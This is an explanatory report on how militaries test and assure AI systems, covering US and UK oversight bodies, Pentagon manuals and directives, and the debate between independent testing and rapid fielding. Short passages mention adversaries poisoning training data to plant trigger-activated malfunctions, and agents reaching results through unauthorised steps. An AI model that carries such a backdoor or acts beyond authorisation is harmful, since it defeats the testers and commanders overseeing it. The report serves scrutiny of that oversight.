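# Testing, evaluation and assurance of military AI: who should test it, when, and what should be reported

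## Military AI, its tests and the bodies that run them

Testing, evaluation and assurance of military AI is the work armed forces do to find out how an AI system behaves and whether they can rely on it. For most equipment, such as a radar, engineers write down what it should do, testers check a few units, and everyone assumes the rest will perform the same way. That assumption is less safe for AI systems because much of their behaviour comes from data instead of a written design, their makers change them often, and some of them build up a memory in use that alters what they do next. Armed forces are still buying them, for jobs that range from labelling photographs to proposing plans of attack.

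### Four kinds of system

Perception software turns sensor data into labels such as "truck" or "tree". The best-known military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by picking out objects in drone video. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), points out that a wrong label is a much more serious mistake when a targeting decision relies on it. It also notes that Maven's software was added to a major Air Force intelligence system only after that system was in service, and outside the usual purchasing process.

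Uncrewed vehicles move with nobody aboard, and software does some or all of the steering. One example is a supply truck that follows a track and slows down for obstacles. Such a truck usually contains perception software, so mislabelling an object can directly cause a wrong movement. Performance also depends heavily on where the vehicle operates. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warns against expecting a system designed for American interstates to perform well on British country roads.

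A decision-support system advises a human who makes the decision. For example, a planning officer might type an objective into an aid that runs on a language model. The aid would return several courses of action, with the supplies and timings each would need, and none would go ahead until the officer picked one.

An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical one that keeps a naval task group's shared picture of the sea up to date. The system looks for gaps in the picture, decides which ship's radar or which aircraft to query next, and carries what it has gathered from one watch to the next. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) launched Agent Network, a programme whose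 agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

The kinds overlap. Agent Network is both decision support and agentic, and the officer's planning aid becomes agentic once it remembers earlier sessions and hands parts of the job, such as supply or strike options, to other agents. The difference between decision support and agentic AI matters to a tester because an officer can inspect a single answer on its merits, whereas an agent may reach a good-looking answer in an unacceptable way, for instance by taking a step nobody authorised.

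### Why their behaviour is hard to predict

The main problem is that nobody writes a complete specification. In ordinary software, engineers break a broad requirement into smaller ones until each piece of code meets a listed requirement, and testers can check these one by one. Machine learning skips much of this process. Developers show the software many labelled examples, and training produces a rule that roughly fits them. According to Dstl, the training data partly expresses the requirements, for example by showing which pictures should count as cats. Anything missing from the examples is also missing from the requirements, and developers cannot simply inspect the finished model to see how it will treat such a case. The National Academies committee was certain that models in service would meet such cases and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

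Learned rules can also be brittle. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a briefing on a Pentagon guidebook for testers, lists small and sometimes undetectable changes in input among the things that alter a system's output. A picture that looks the same to a person can get a different label. An enemy can search for such changes, or tamper with a little of the training data so that the model malfunctions only when a particular cue appears. Dstl warns that this tampering is very hard to spot. A tester who sees the software recognise a tank in one photograph therefore has less reason than common sense would suggest to expect it to recognise a tank in the next.

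Perception software normally gives an image the same label every time, but a language model can answer the same question differently from run to run, even under settings that users expect to prevent it. Richard and colleagues argue that this variation builds up when a model works in steps, because each step starts from the output of the one before. Two headquarters staffs could give the same planning system an identical problem and get different plans, even if neither made an error.

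If each step in a chain of twenty succeeded 98% of the time, and an error at one step did not affect the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 67% of the time. In practice, steps do affect one another, so testers cannot simply multiply their success rates. They have to run the whole chain many times and report how widely the results vary.

Developers retrain models as conditions shift, and Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Hardware matters because the computer in a vehicle is often smaller than the one that trained the model, and may store numbers less precisely. Testers can record an approved version's performance as a baseline and watch for drift, meaning a change in performance over time. They can also agree in advance which events, such as a model update or a move to a new theatre, will make the earlier evidence insufficient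 and trigger a re-test. Agents with a memory make this harder because they may behave differently after a month of use, even though nobody has installed anything and their configuration records show no change.

Performance also depends on the user. Jordan and Sparrow break a model's trustworthiness into three parts: it dependably does well what its designers built it for, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Laboratory tests of the software alone cannot establish the third part. A planning aid with a modest error rate may serve sceptical staff well but mislead tired staff who accept its first suggestion. Dstl adds that a system's safety should not depend on superhuman efforts from its users, such as instant reactions in a confusing situation.

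The guidebook that Jordan and Sparrow present concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It was never feasible for any complex system, so testers have always sampled. With conventional software, they sort inputs into groups that should all get the same treatment, try one or two from each group, and trust the result for the rest. Brittleness and run-to-run variation make it less safe to generalize this way with AI, because a model may treat two inputs differently even if they look alike to the tester. Testers can still choose their samples sensibly. Dstl suggests starting with the inputs expected in use, and giving separate attention to inputs caused by a failure elsewhere, such as a broken camera, and inputs from an attacker.

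### From a test to a decision to field

Several words in this field sound interchangeable and are not. Suppose an army wants software that finds trucks in drone video, and has asked for it to find at least nine in ten. Testing means producing data about how the software behaves under stated conditions: a trial crew flies over a desert range, and the software finds 940 of the 1,000 trucks that pass beneath the camera. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria, and here 94 per cent clears the bar of 90. (British documents sometimes use the words more narrowly. For Dstl, a test is a pass-or-fail check of a single function, and an evaluation combines many tests and some experimental use into an overall judgement.)

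After testing, a responsible authority, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system by weighing the evidence against need, cost and time. A commander with no other means of reconnaissance might accept software that finds only seven trucks in ten. Another might turn down the version that passed because it costs too much or arrives too late.

Assurance means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use, and also the work of establishing that confidence. Dstl says that assurance does not guarantee anything. A system needs more assurance when failure is more likely or would be more serious, and when more units are in use for longer. Thousands of vehicles in service for years need far more evidence than a handful on a short trial.

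Armed forces split their testing into two broad types. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check specifications. Operational testing has typical military users operate the system in realistic conditions, to see whether it works for its mission. In the truck example, a developmental tester might run stored video through the software and discover that it confuses trucks with shipping containers. An operational tester would give the system to an ordinary drone crew, at the end of a long shift with dust on the lens, and see whether the crew finds the enemy's trucks in time to act.

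Contractors and the government both do developmental testing, while the government is responsible for operational testing, which comes before full-rate production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for the US Congress. The National Academies committee describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. An aircraft goes back to the engineers if it fails developmental testing and moves on to operational testing if it passes. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. Once it passes both, units receive it, and some years later the Air Force declares it fully capable, ending its testing and development.

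AI has no such end point if developers must keep retraining it. The committee concluded that a process which had worked well for most Air Force weapons for seventy years fails for AI. Some testers agree that the old sequence must be replaced, though partly for other reasons. Writing on behalf of the US Army's test command, Gaydon and Barrett (2026) open *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* with an admission: "Testing costs too much and takes too long. Guilty." They say the command is changing its step-by-step model, in which contractor, developmental and operational tests follow one another with little feedback before a final summary.

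### The assurance case

Test results need to be accompanied by an explanation of why anyone should rely on them. Engineers provide this in an assurance case, a structured document containing claims about a system, evidence for them and an argument linking the two. A very small assurance case for the truck-finding software could read as follows.

- **Claim:** in daytime video of open desert, taken by this camera from this height, version 3 of the software finds at least nine trucks in ten.
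- **Evidence:** in the range trial, version 3 found 940 trucks out of 1,000.
- **Argument:** the trial used the same camera, height, terrain and software version that the unit will use; none of the trial footage had appeared in the training data; and with 1,000 independent sightings, chance alone should shift the result by only about one and a half percentage points either way. The unit can therefore expect much the same performance.

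The conditions in the claim (desert, daylight, this camera, this height) make up the operating envelope, within which the authority has approved the system for use. If the unit moves to a snowy forest, the evidence is still true, since the software did find those 940 trucks, but the argument no longer holds and the claim doesn't cover snow. A new version of the software would undermine the argument in a similar way. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the part most likely to fail for agentic systems in general. They worry that a programme can complete every required test without establishing a good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

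Real cases contain many claims, and the evidence for them comes from how developers built the product as well as from tests. In the truck example, part of the case would cover who labelled the training images and who checked the labels. A sound case also needs evidence against the system. According to Dstl, a team that has found none probably has not looked hard enough.

### Who oversees whom

In the United States, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing under rules that include a manual on AI. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* makes the Director independent of the officials who buy weapons and lets the Director take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The head of each military department must promptly report operational test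 results to the Director. The Director must report every year to the Secretary and to Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the law as Congress amended it in December 2025.

Each service has an operational test agency that runs the tests: the Army Test and Evaluation Command (which also does developmental testing), the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The arrangement dates to 1970. AFOTEC's *A Brief History of the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center* (2022) recounts that a presidential panel recommended that year that every service have a test body independent of both developer and user, reporting directly to the service's chief. The Navy's force advises the Chief of Naval Operations,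 according to AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations*, a private reference page. The U.S. Army describes its test command as working "in direct support of" the Army's Transformation and Training Command to inform the Army's senior leaders. The Chief Digital and AI Office, a headquarters office for AI across the whole department, supplies frameworks for testing AI, while the service agencies run the operational tests.

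In the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Defence sets the rules for military AI, mainly through a policy called JSP 936. The commands of the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force report to the ministry and apply those rules to their own systems. Each major defence organisation names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for its compliance. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an agency of the ministry, advises it on methods.

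### Four views

People who agree on most of this still disagree about what armed forces should do. Some think testers independent of the builders and buyers should try out every system in realistic conditions before any unit relies on it. Others would field systems quickly and evaluate them in use, arguing that early test evidence goes stale and that delay also does harm. A third group would make each service responsible for assurance under common rules from the ministry, since each knows its own missions best. The most restrictive view is that authorities should approve only uses narrow enough for tests to cover, or ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

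## The case for independent testing before fielding

The companies that build a weapon want to sell it, and the officials who buy it have budgets and careers that depend on its success. A weak system can pass without anyone lying, because people in either group can choose flat terrain, clear weather or the measure on which the system does best, and sincerely think each choice reasonable. Supporters of independent testing therefore want people who answer to neither group to test the system in realistic conditions and report the results before units depend on it.

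Congress's auditors at GAO have reported on the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes every year for more than two decades. They find that programmes tend to start from unrealistic business cases, which include optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in testing. Tests then reveal faults that nobody had planned for, costs rise, schedules slip and the weapon does less than its backers promised. Programme officials often blame the tests for the delay, but GAO compares testing to the canary in the coal mine, because the problems usually existed before testing began. This evidence is about weapons in general, and it shows that insiders are too optimistic, not that they rig tests, but such optimism is enough to support the case for independent testing.

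Insiders can also overstate an AI system's accuracy without meaning to, by reporting the same test score they used to pick the best version. Suppose a contractor trains twenty versions of the truck-finding software, each of which really finds 90 per cent of trucks, and scores them all on the same 200 trucks. Chance will typically move the scores about two percentage points either side of 90, and if the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will score around 94. The contractor reasonably submits that version and quotes its score, but in the field it finds 90 per cent, which is what a tester using 200 trucks the contractor had never seen would have measured on average. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tried.

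Independent testing should come before fielding because a bad result is harder to act on once a brigade has trained on a system, reassigned the analysts who used to do the job and planned operations around it. Mistakes made in the meantime may also have worse consequences than a failed mission. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the danger of friendly fire and pointed out that a serious incident could lead host countries to restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

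### The Director's powers

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides the last independent check on military testing. The Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, writes policy for operational testing, and monitors how the services carry it out. The office also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its own weapons do. GAO notes that the law requires the Director to approve operational test plans for major defence acquisition programmes.

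Approval of the test plan matters because the plan sets the terrain, the weather, the number of runs, the skill of the crew and what the mock enemy may do. A service that wanted an easy pass would try to get it through these choices. The Director can refuse to approve an easy test, but other officials decide whether to field the system. The Director can influence that decision through the report. A department can still field a weapon after an unfavorable report, but Congress will have been informed.

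The Director's authority over AI comes from several sections of Title 10, a section of a 2021 defence act and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Programmes on the Director's oversight list need the Director's approval to depart from the AI testing rules. Other programmes must follow the same rules but do not need that approval to depart from them.

### Testing an AI system under Manual 5000.101

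DoD Instruction 5000.98 sets the general rules under which the Department of Defense plans, funds, carries out and reports on operational and live-fire tests throughout a system's life, including after fielding. *DOD Manual 5000.101*, in force since 9 December 2024, adds rules specific to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The department's guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testers have the most mature methods for it. The guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but the department intends to extend it to both once their test procedures mature. This leaves out planning aids built on language models and most of the agents that armed forces are now buying. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since test plans must still allow for "hallucinations",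 a fault of generative models.

Responsibility for testing a system that the manual does cover falls on several people.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Programme manager, who runs the purchase | Gives testers access to training data and model specifications; provides infrastructure; plans upkeep and re-testing after fielding |
| Integrated test team, a working group for the programme | Brings in AI experts; helps choose performance measures; records unexpected behaviour; gets testers' needs into contracts |
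| Operational test agency | Plans and runs the operational tests; holds back data for them |
| Live-fire test organisation | Tests the system against attacks, including attacks on its data and model; holds back its own test data |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approves the developmental test strategy for the programmes under that office's oversight |
| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Issues guidance on AI testing and helps develop common tools |

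Developers train a model on one dataset and tune it with a second, the validation set. They and the testers share a third, the test set, so that both measure the trained model's performance on the same data. Developers never see the fourth, the independent test set. It shares no items with the other three and must represent real operating conditions, with some familiar material and some examples unlike anything in training. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. A contractor with twenty versions of a model could still pick one that scored well on the shared test set by luck, but that luck would not carry over to independent test images that nobody at the company had seen.

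The programme then writes a test strategy, usually called a Test and Evaluation Master Plan. How much testing it proposes depends on how likely a failure is and what a failure would do to the mission. The strategy has to contain short documents known as data cards and model cards, which record where the data came from, what each model is for and where it performs badly. It also has to cover:

- how testers will build the independent test set and keep it current;
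- which simulations will stand in for rare or dangerous events, and how testers will check that the simulations are sound;
- how they will assess safety, and how well people and the system work together;
- how the system meets the department's five AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable);
- which measures they will repeat after fielding, and how someone will watch for changes that call for more tests.

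The test agencies' own plans are more detailed. They have to distinguish real data from synthetic data and state when and how often developers train the models, including whether training continues during the test. A system that learns during a two-week trial will have changed slightly by the end, and a single average score would hide the change. Testers can examine a company's training data, model settings and trained parameters only if the company has agreed to hand them over, so they need to work with the programme manager early to write that access into the contract.

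The first measures are the model's recall, the share of real trucks that it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported trucks that are real. In the range trial described earlier, the software found 940 trucks out of 1,000, a recall of 94 per cent. If it had also raised 260 false alarms, its precision would have been 940 out of 1,200, or 78 per cent, and a commander who struck every reported truck would have hit something else more than one time in five. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when targets are rare. If one image in a hundred contains a truck, software that always answers "no truck" is 99 per cent accurate.

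Testers have to judge the whole system in the hands of its users, because good model scores alone are not enough. They assess its operational effectiveness (whether it gets the mission done), its suitability (whether ordinary units can operate and maintain it) and, where relevant, its survivability and lethality. For AI, they also check whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice strange behaviour in time to step in. Testers measure workload and response time as well. Live-fire testing, which for a tank means firing weapons at it, for AI includes poisoning the model's data and feeding it inputs designed to fool it.

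Testers also have to judge the test itself, by setting criteria for how much the test data should differ from the training data and how closely it should match the place where units will use the system. A trial full of footage that resembles the training footage would do poorly on the first criterion, however high the software scored. The manual contains no pass mark. Each programme takes the required performance from its own requirements, so a system could pass a very thorough test and still have met only a low standard.

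After fielding, testing has to keep pace with changes to the model. Testers support monitoring that can catch data drift early, raise an alert or disengage the system, and return it to an earlier version or a safer mode if it does not behave as intended. They evaluate the system again when an update or drift has changed its performance. But under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager, who belongs to the buying side, develops the criteria that trigger a new operational test. For someone worried about insiders' incentives, this is the weakest part of the manual, because a manager who wants fewer tests can propose fewer triggers. This is harder to do in a programme on the oversight list, because the Director's office reviews its test documents.

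### Weapons that choose their own targets

Armed systems with autonomous functions face further rules in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The department issued this directive in November 2012 and last revised it, as far as the public record shows, in January 2023. The revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a new working group. According to the trade news site Breaking Defense, the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

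The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its rules also cover some semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says tests must show that these weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Tests must also show that the weapons complete their attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, and that if they cannot, they break off or get more input from the operator. If a system's operating state changes, for instance through further learning, testers must show again that it is safe and works as intended.

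These requirements are hard to test. A range trial with a scripted opponent would not meet the requirement on adaptive adversaries, because the people playing the enemy must be free to find and exploit weaknesses. The requirement on area and time also needs evidence other than a recognition score. Testers must find out what the weapon does when it has found no target and its permitted time is running out.

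Senior officials also review these weapons twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve them before formal development. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve them again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". A recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

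This arrangement only partly meets the demand for independence. The Pentagon's senior acquisition official helps approve the weapon for fielding, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a representative on the working group that advises the reviewers. The Director's findings can inform the decision, but the Director has no vote. Outsiders also have little evidence for judging whether the review ever stops a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

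Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a weapon. Officials tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike meets the same definition once no human has to intervene. If that is right, a reviewer could examine each drone in a swarm but never the program commanding them. The paper calls for the definition to cover any such software. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill goes further and would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could bring in many tools that only advise a human.

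On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might increase the risks to American troops. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one and, if so, whether it tests autonomous weapons any differently. Congress should know if it has, because the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

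Some senators would prefer to set rules for military AI in law rather than leave them to a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. That would be a gain for supporters of independent testing, since a Secretary could no longer remove those rules alone.

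### The cuts to the Director's office

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Director's office to eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to lay off some of its civilian staff. A second memorandum, issued in November to speed up the fielding of urgently needed weapons, included orders to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO's audit records both orders, but GAO had already sent the Pentagon a draft when the November memorandum came out, so it did not assess what the November changes would do.

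The charge of redundancy has some merit. A single programme may have to satisfy the contractor's testers, the service's developmental testers, its operational test agency, an Under Secretary's staff and the Director's staff, and some of them will ask for the same data in different formats. But all the service's testers, however independent of the programme, work for a service that may badly want the weapon. The Director does not work for the service, so removing the Director's check as a duplicate would remove the only operational tester outside it.

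The cuts left the Director's legal duties in place, including approval of test plans for major programmes. How useful that approval is depends on whether reviewers notice flaws in the plans, such as a test set that closely resembles the training set or the lack of a trial with tired operators. Few people can spot such flaws in an AI programme. The same office produced Manual 5000.101 and would be the natural author of its extension to generative AI. That extension was still unwritten when the order to cut civilian staff came, less than six months after the manual took effect.

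### Is independent testing too slow?

Critics say that independent testing suits an aircraft better than an AI model, which may change every month. If a test takes half a year to plan, run and write up, the report will describe a version no longer in use. American weapons do take a long time to arrive. In June 2025 GAO found that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from 10 years for the 82 programmes it examined in 2019.

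GAO's audit of test policy, published in December 2025, gives the critics some support. The auditors had studied how leading companies develop products that combine hardware and software, and drew four practices from them:

- bring testers in when the programme is first taking shape;
- test in repeated short cycles, working towards a first version that is good enough to be useful;
- give testers the developers' digital tools, such as a digital twin (a virtual copy of the system);
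- collect users' opinions throughout.

The auditors then compared these practices with the Pentagon's binding test policies. The rules for software and urgent purchases included some of the practices, but the rules for major programmes and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, largely left them out. Major programmes and the middle tier account for most of what the Pentagon spends on buying weapons. The Army, Navy and Air Force had generally added nothing about these practices to the department's rules, and the auditors found the same gaps in the documents of the weapon programmes they examined.

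The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The audit covered weapons of all kinds, so it can't show how much time AI programmes lose to late testing. But testing once, near the end of development, is presumably worse for a model that changes often than for most other systems.

Defenders of independent testing point out that none of the four practices calls for less independence. GAO wants testers to help shape the acquisition strategy from the start, because today they often arrive after the design has become expensive to change. If an operational tester had been involved when the army asked for software that finds nine trucks in ten, the tester could have asked about snow and camouflage netting, and made sure the contract gave the government access to the training data. Developmental and operational testers could then have shared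 results as they worked, which Pentagon policy already encourages as "integrated testing", and the dedicated operational test at the end could have been shorter. The tester would still have worked for someone outside the programme, kept the independent test images private and written the final report without the programme's permission. On this view, independence depends on who controls the hidden data and the report, and very little on when the tester gets involved.

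I think that reply is largely right about the schedule, but it understates a human problem. A tester who has spent two years improving a system with its developers may come to feel partly responsible for it, and will then be more reluctant to fail it. One remedy is to have different people from the same agency run the final test, though they would lack some of the knowledge gained in the early work.

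Frequent updates are harder to deal with. Testers can automate part of the work, as the Department of Defense manual requires wherever possible, and run each new version against the hidden images overnight. A realistic exercise with a drone crew takes longer, so most updates will reach units with new evidence about the model but only old evidence about the people using it. The hidden images also become less useful with repeated testing. Every time developers hear how a version scored, they learn a little about what the images contain, and after dozens of updates they can end up choosing versions that scored well by luck, much as the contractor did with the shared set. The manual says the independent test set should grow over time, which means somebody has to keep collecting realistic footage that no developer has seen for as long as the system is in use.

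## The case for fielding quickly and evaluating in use

If developers update a model every month, and each round of testing makes the hidden test images a little less useful, independent testers will always be somewhat behind. Many Pentagon officials conclude that armed forces should give AI systems to users early, watch how they perform and fix faults as they appear. They consider this a form of evaluation, and believe that units doing real work produce better evidence than a test range, and sooner.

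### What delay costs

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that American service members "will pay the price in combat" if the country loses its technological lead, according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. Suppose, for example, that an enemy changes its jamming every six weeks and an army takes a year to approve new drone software. By the time each version reaches the front, the enemy will have replaced the jamming that the software was tested against.

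Delay also causes deaths that are hard to count. Investigators can trace a death caused by a faulty system to the people who approved it, but nobody investigates the test schedule when a soldier dies because a useful system was still being tested. Even conscientious officials will tend to test for too long if they are blamed for bad systems but never for late ones.

Approval can take years even when a need is urgent. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the Navy ordered in 2012 after an urgent request. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to retire it in 2024. Testing doesn't account for all of those years, since development was still going on. Even after the Navy cleared it, accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020. In Ukraine, testing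 and approving an uncrewed system typically took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, they simply stop using it.

Early users can also reveal that a system solves the wrong problem. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, draws this lesson from Project Maven. Its engineers expected the software to relieve analysts who watched drone footage for sixteen hours a day. The software found the objects, but this alone did not help the analysts much because they still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and copy results into slides. The engineers learned this by working alongside them. Testing the model's recall and precision could have produced a perfect score without revealing the problem.

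Supporters of quick fielding add that no test range can reproduce the conditions of war. The Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered Switchblade attack drones quickly by its own standards, but they performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine. The example supports both sides. Steckler blames limited initial testing, and a harsher jamming trial might have exposed the weakness. But to design that trial, testers would have needed to learn what Russian jammers were doing at the time from people at the front.

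Wide use also turns up rare faults. Suppose a planning aid makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 tasks. A trial of 200 tasks has only about an 18 per cent chance of producing it. If 500 staff officers each use the aid ten times a day, the chance that it appears on the first day is over 99 per cent. Developers can correct it in the next release, but somebody must recognise and report it before it does harm.

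### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) made speed its policy in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The department is to make the ability to meet that target a primary criterion when it buys models. Thirty days is enough to run automated tests, but hardly enough to plan a realistic exercise, find a typical crew and write up the results. The strategy does not require offices to release every new model to every user or for every task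 within that time. An office could in principle release a model for paperwork first and for targeting later, but the strategy does not instruct it to do so.

The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring, and the security authorisations that software needs before it can run on a military network. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

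Under that limit, the board cannot waive the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's approval of test plans for major programmes, because Congress put it in law. Manual 5000.101, which provides for an independent test set that developers never see, is department policy, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. The strategy sets no standard of evidence for a waiver and does not require the board to publish its decisions. The board is also under Michael, who as Under Secretary oversees developmental testing and, since a reorganisation early in 2026, the Chief Digital and AI Office. The same official is therefore responsible for fielding AI quickly, overseeing its testing during development and waiving testing requirements.

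The strategy does include evaluation in use. Hegseth wants the department to give operators AI, gather their feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The office must measure how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. Error rates are not among the required measures, so popular software that is often wrong in ways its users miss could do well on the usage measure.

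Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to set the example:

- **Warfighting:** Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with AI, including semi-autonomous swarms; Agent Network develops agents for planning and targeting; Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- **Intelligence:** Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence.
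- **Office work:** GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents works out how to build agents for routine business.

Each project had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give a first demonstration with the users who would take it over. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote on 18 August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Some work had gone ahead, since more than a million people were already using GenAI.mil and the department had announced the launch of Agent Network in June, but the launch announcement gave outsiders no demonstration results to examine. No public account of the demonstrations appears to have followed by early December. This is a poor start for a strategy that relies on learning from use, because the demonstrations were the first chance to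 show what users had learned.

### A presidential order for speed and rigour

The memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes well beyond autonomous weapons and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and has four pillars:

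- **Adoption:** agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, choose among many suppliers, and make sure that each system suits its intended use.
- **Assurance:** they must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, through measures that include rigorous testing.
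- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, including the protection of Americans' privacy and free speech.

The memorandum defines the four qualities under assurance, and each definition would require a different test. The right-hand column below applies them to the truck-finding software from earlier.

| Quality | Definition | What a tester might check |
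|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Whether it finds nine trucks in ten in daylight over open desert |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | How much worse it gets in snow, or when the enemy uses decoys |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Whether it stops reporting civilian lorries when the unit wants only military ones |
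| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Whether a crew notices a run of false alarms and can shut it off |

These definitions require a lot of testing. The definition of robustness alone requires testing outside the operating envelope, and programme managers in a hurry would be tempted to test only within it. But the memorandum sets no thresholds, so agencies still have to decide how robust a system must be.

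To support the assurance pillar, agencies must also prioritize research that improves the four qualities. By 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to draft a joint strategy for managing AI risks and submit common test methods for review. A plan for computing facilities, due in September, was supposed to include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. The public record doesn't show whether the agencies finished this work, and some of the test methods may stay classified.

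Another clause, which came out of a dispute over who controls military AI, could help testers. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce it, a supplier cannot quietly replace the version that testers approved.

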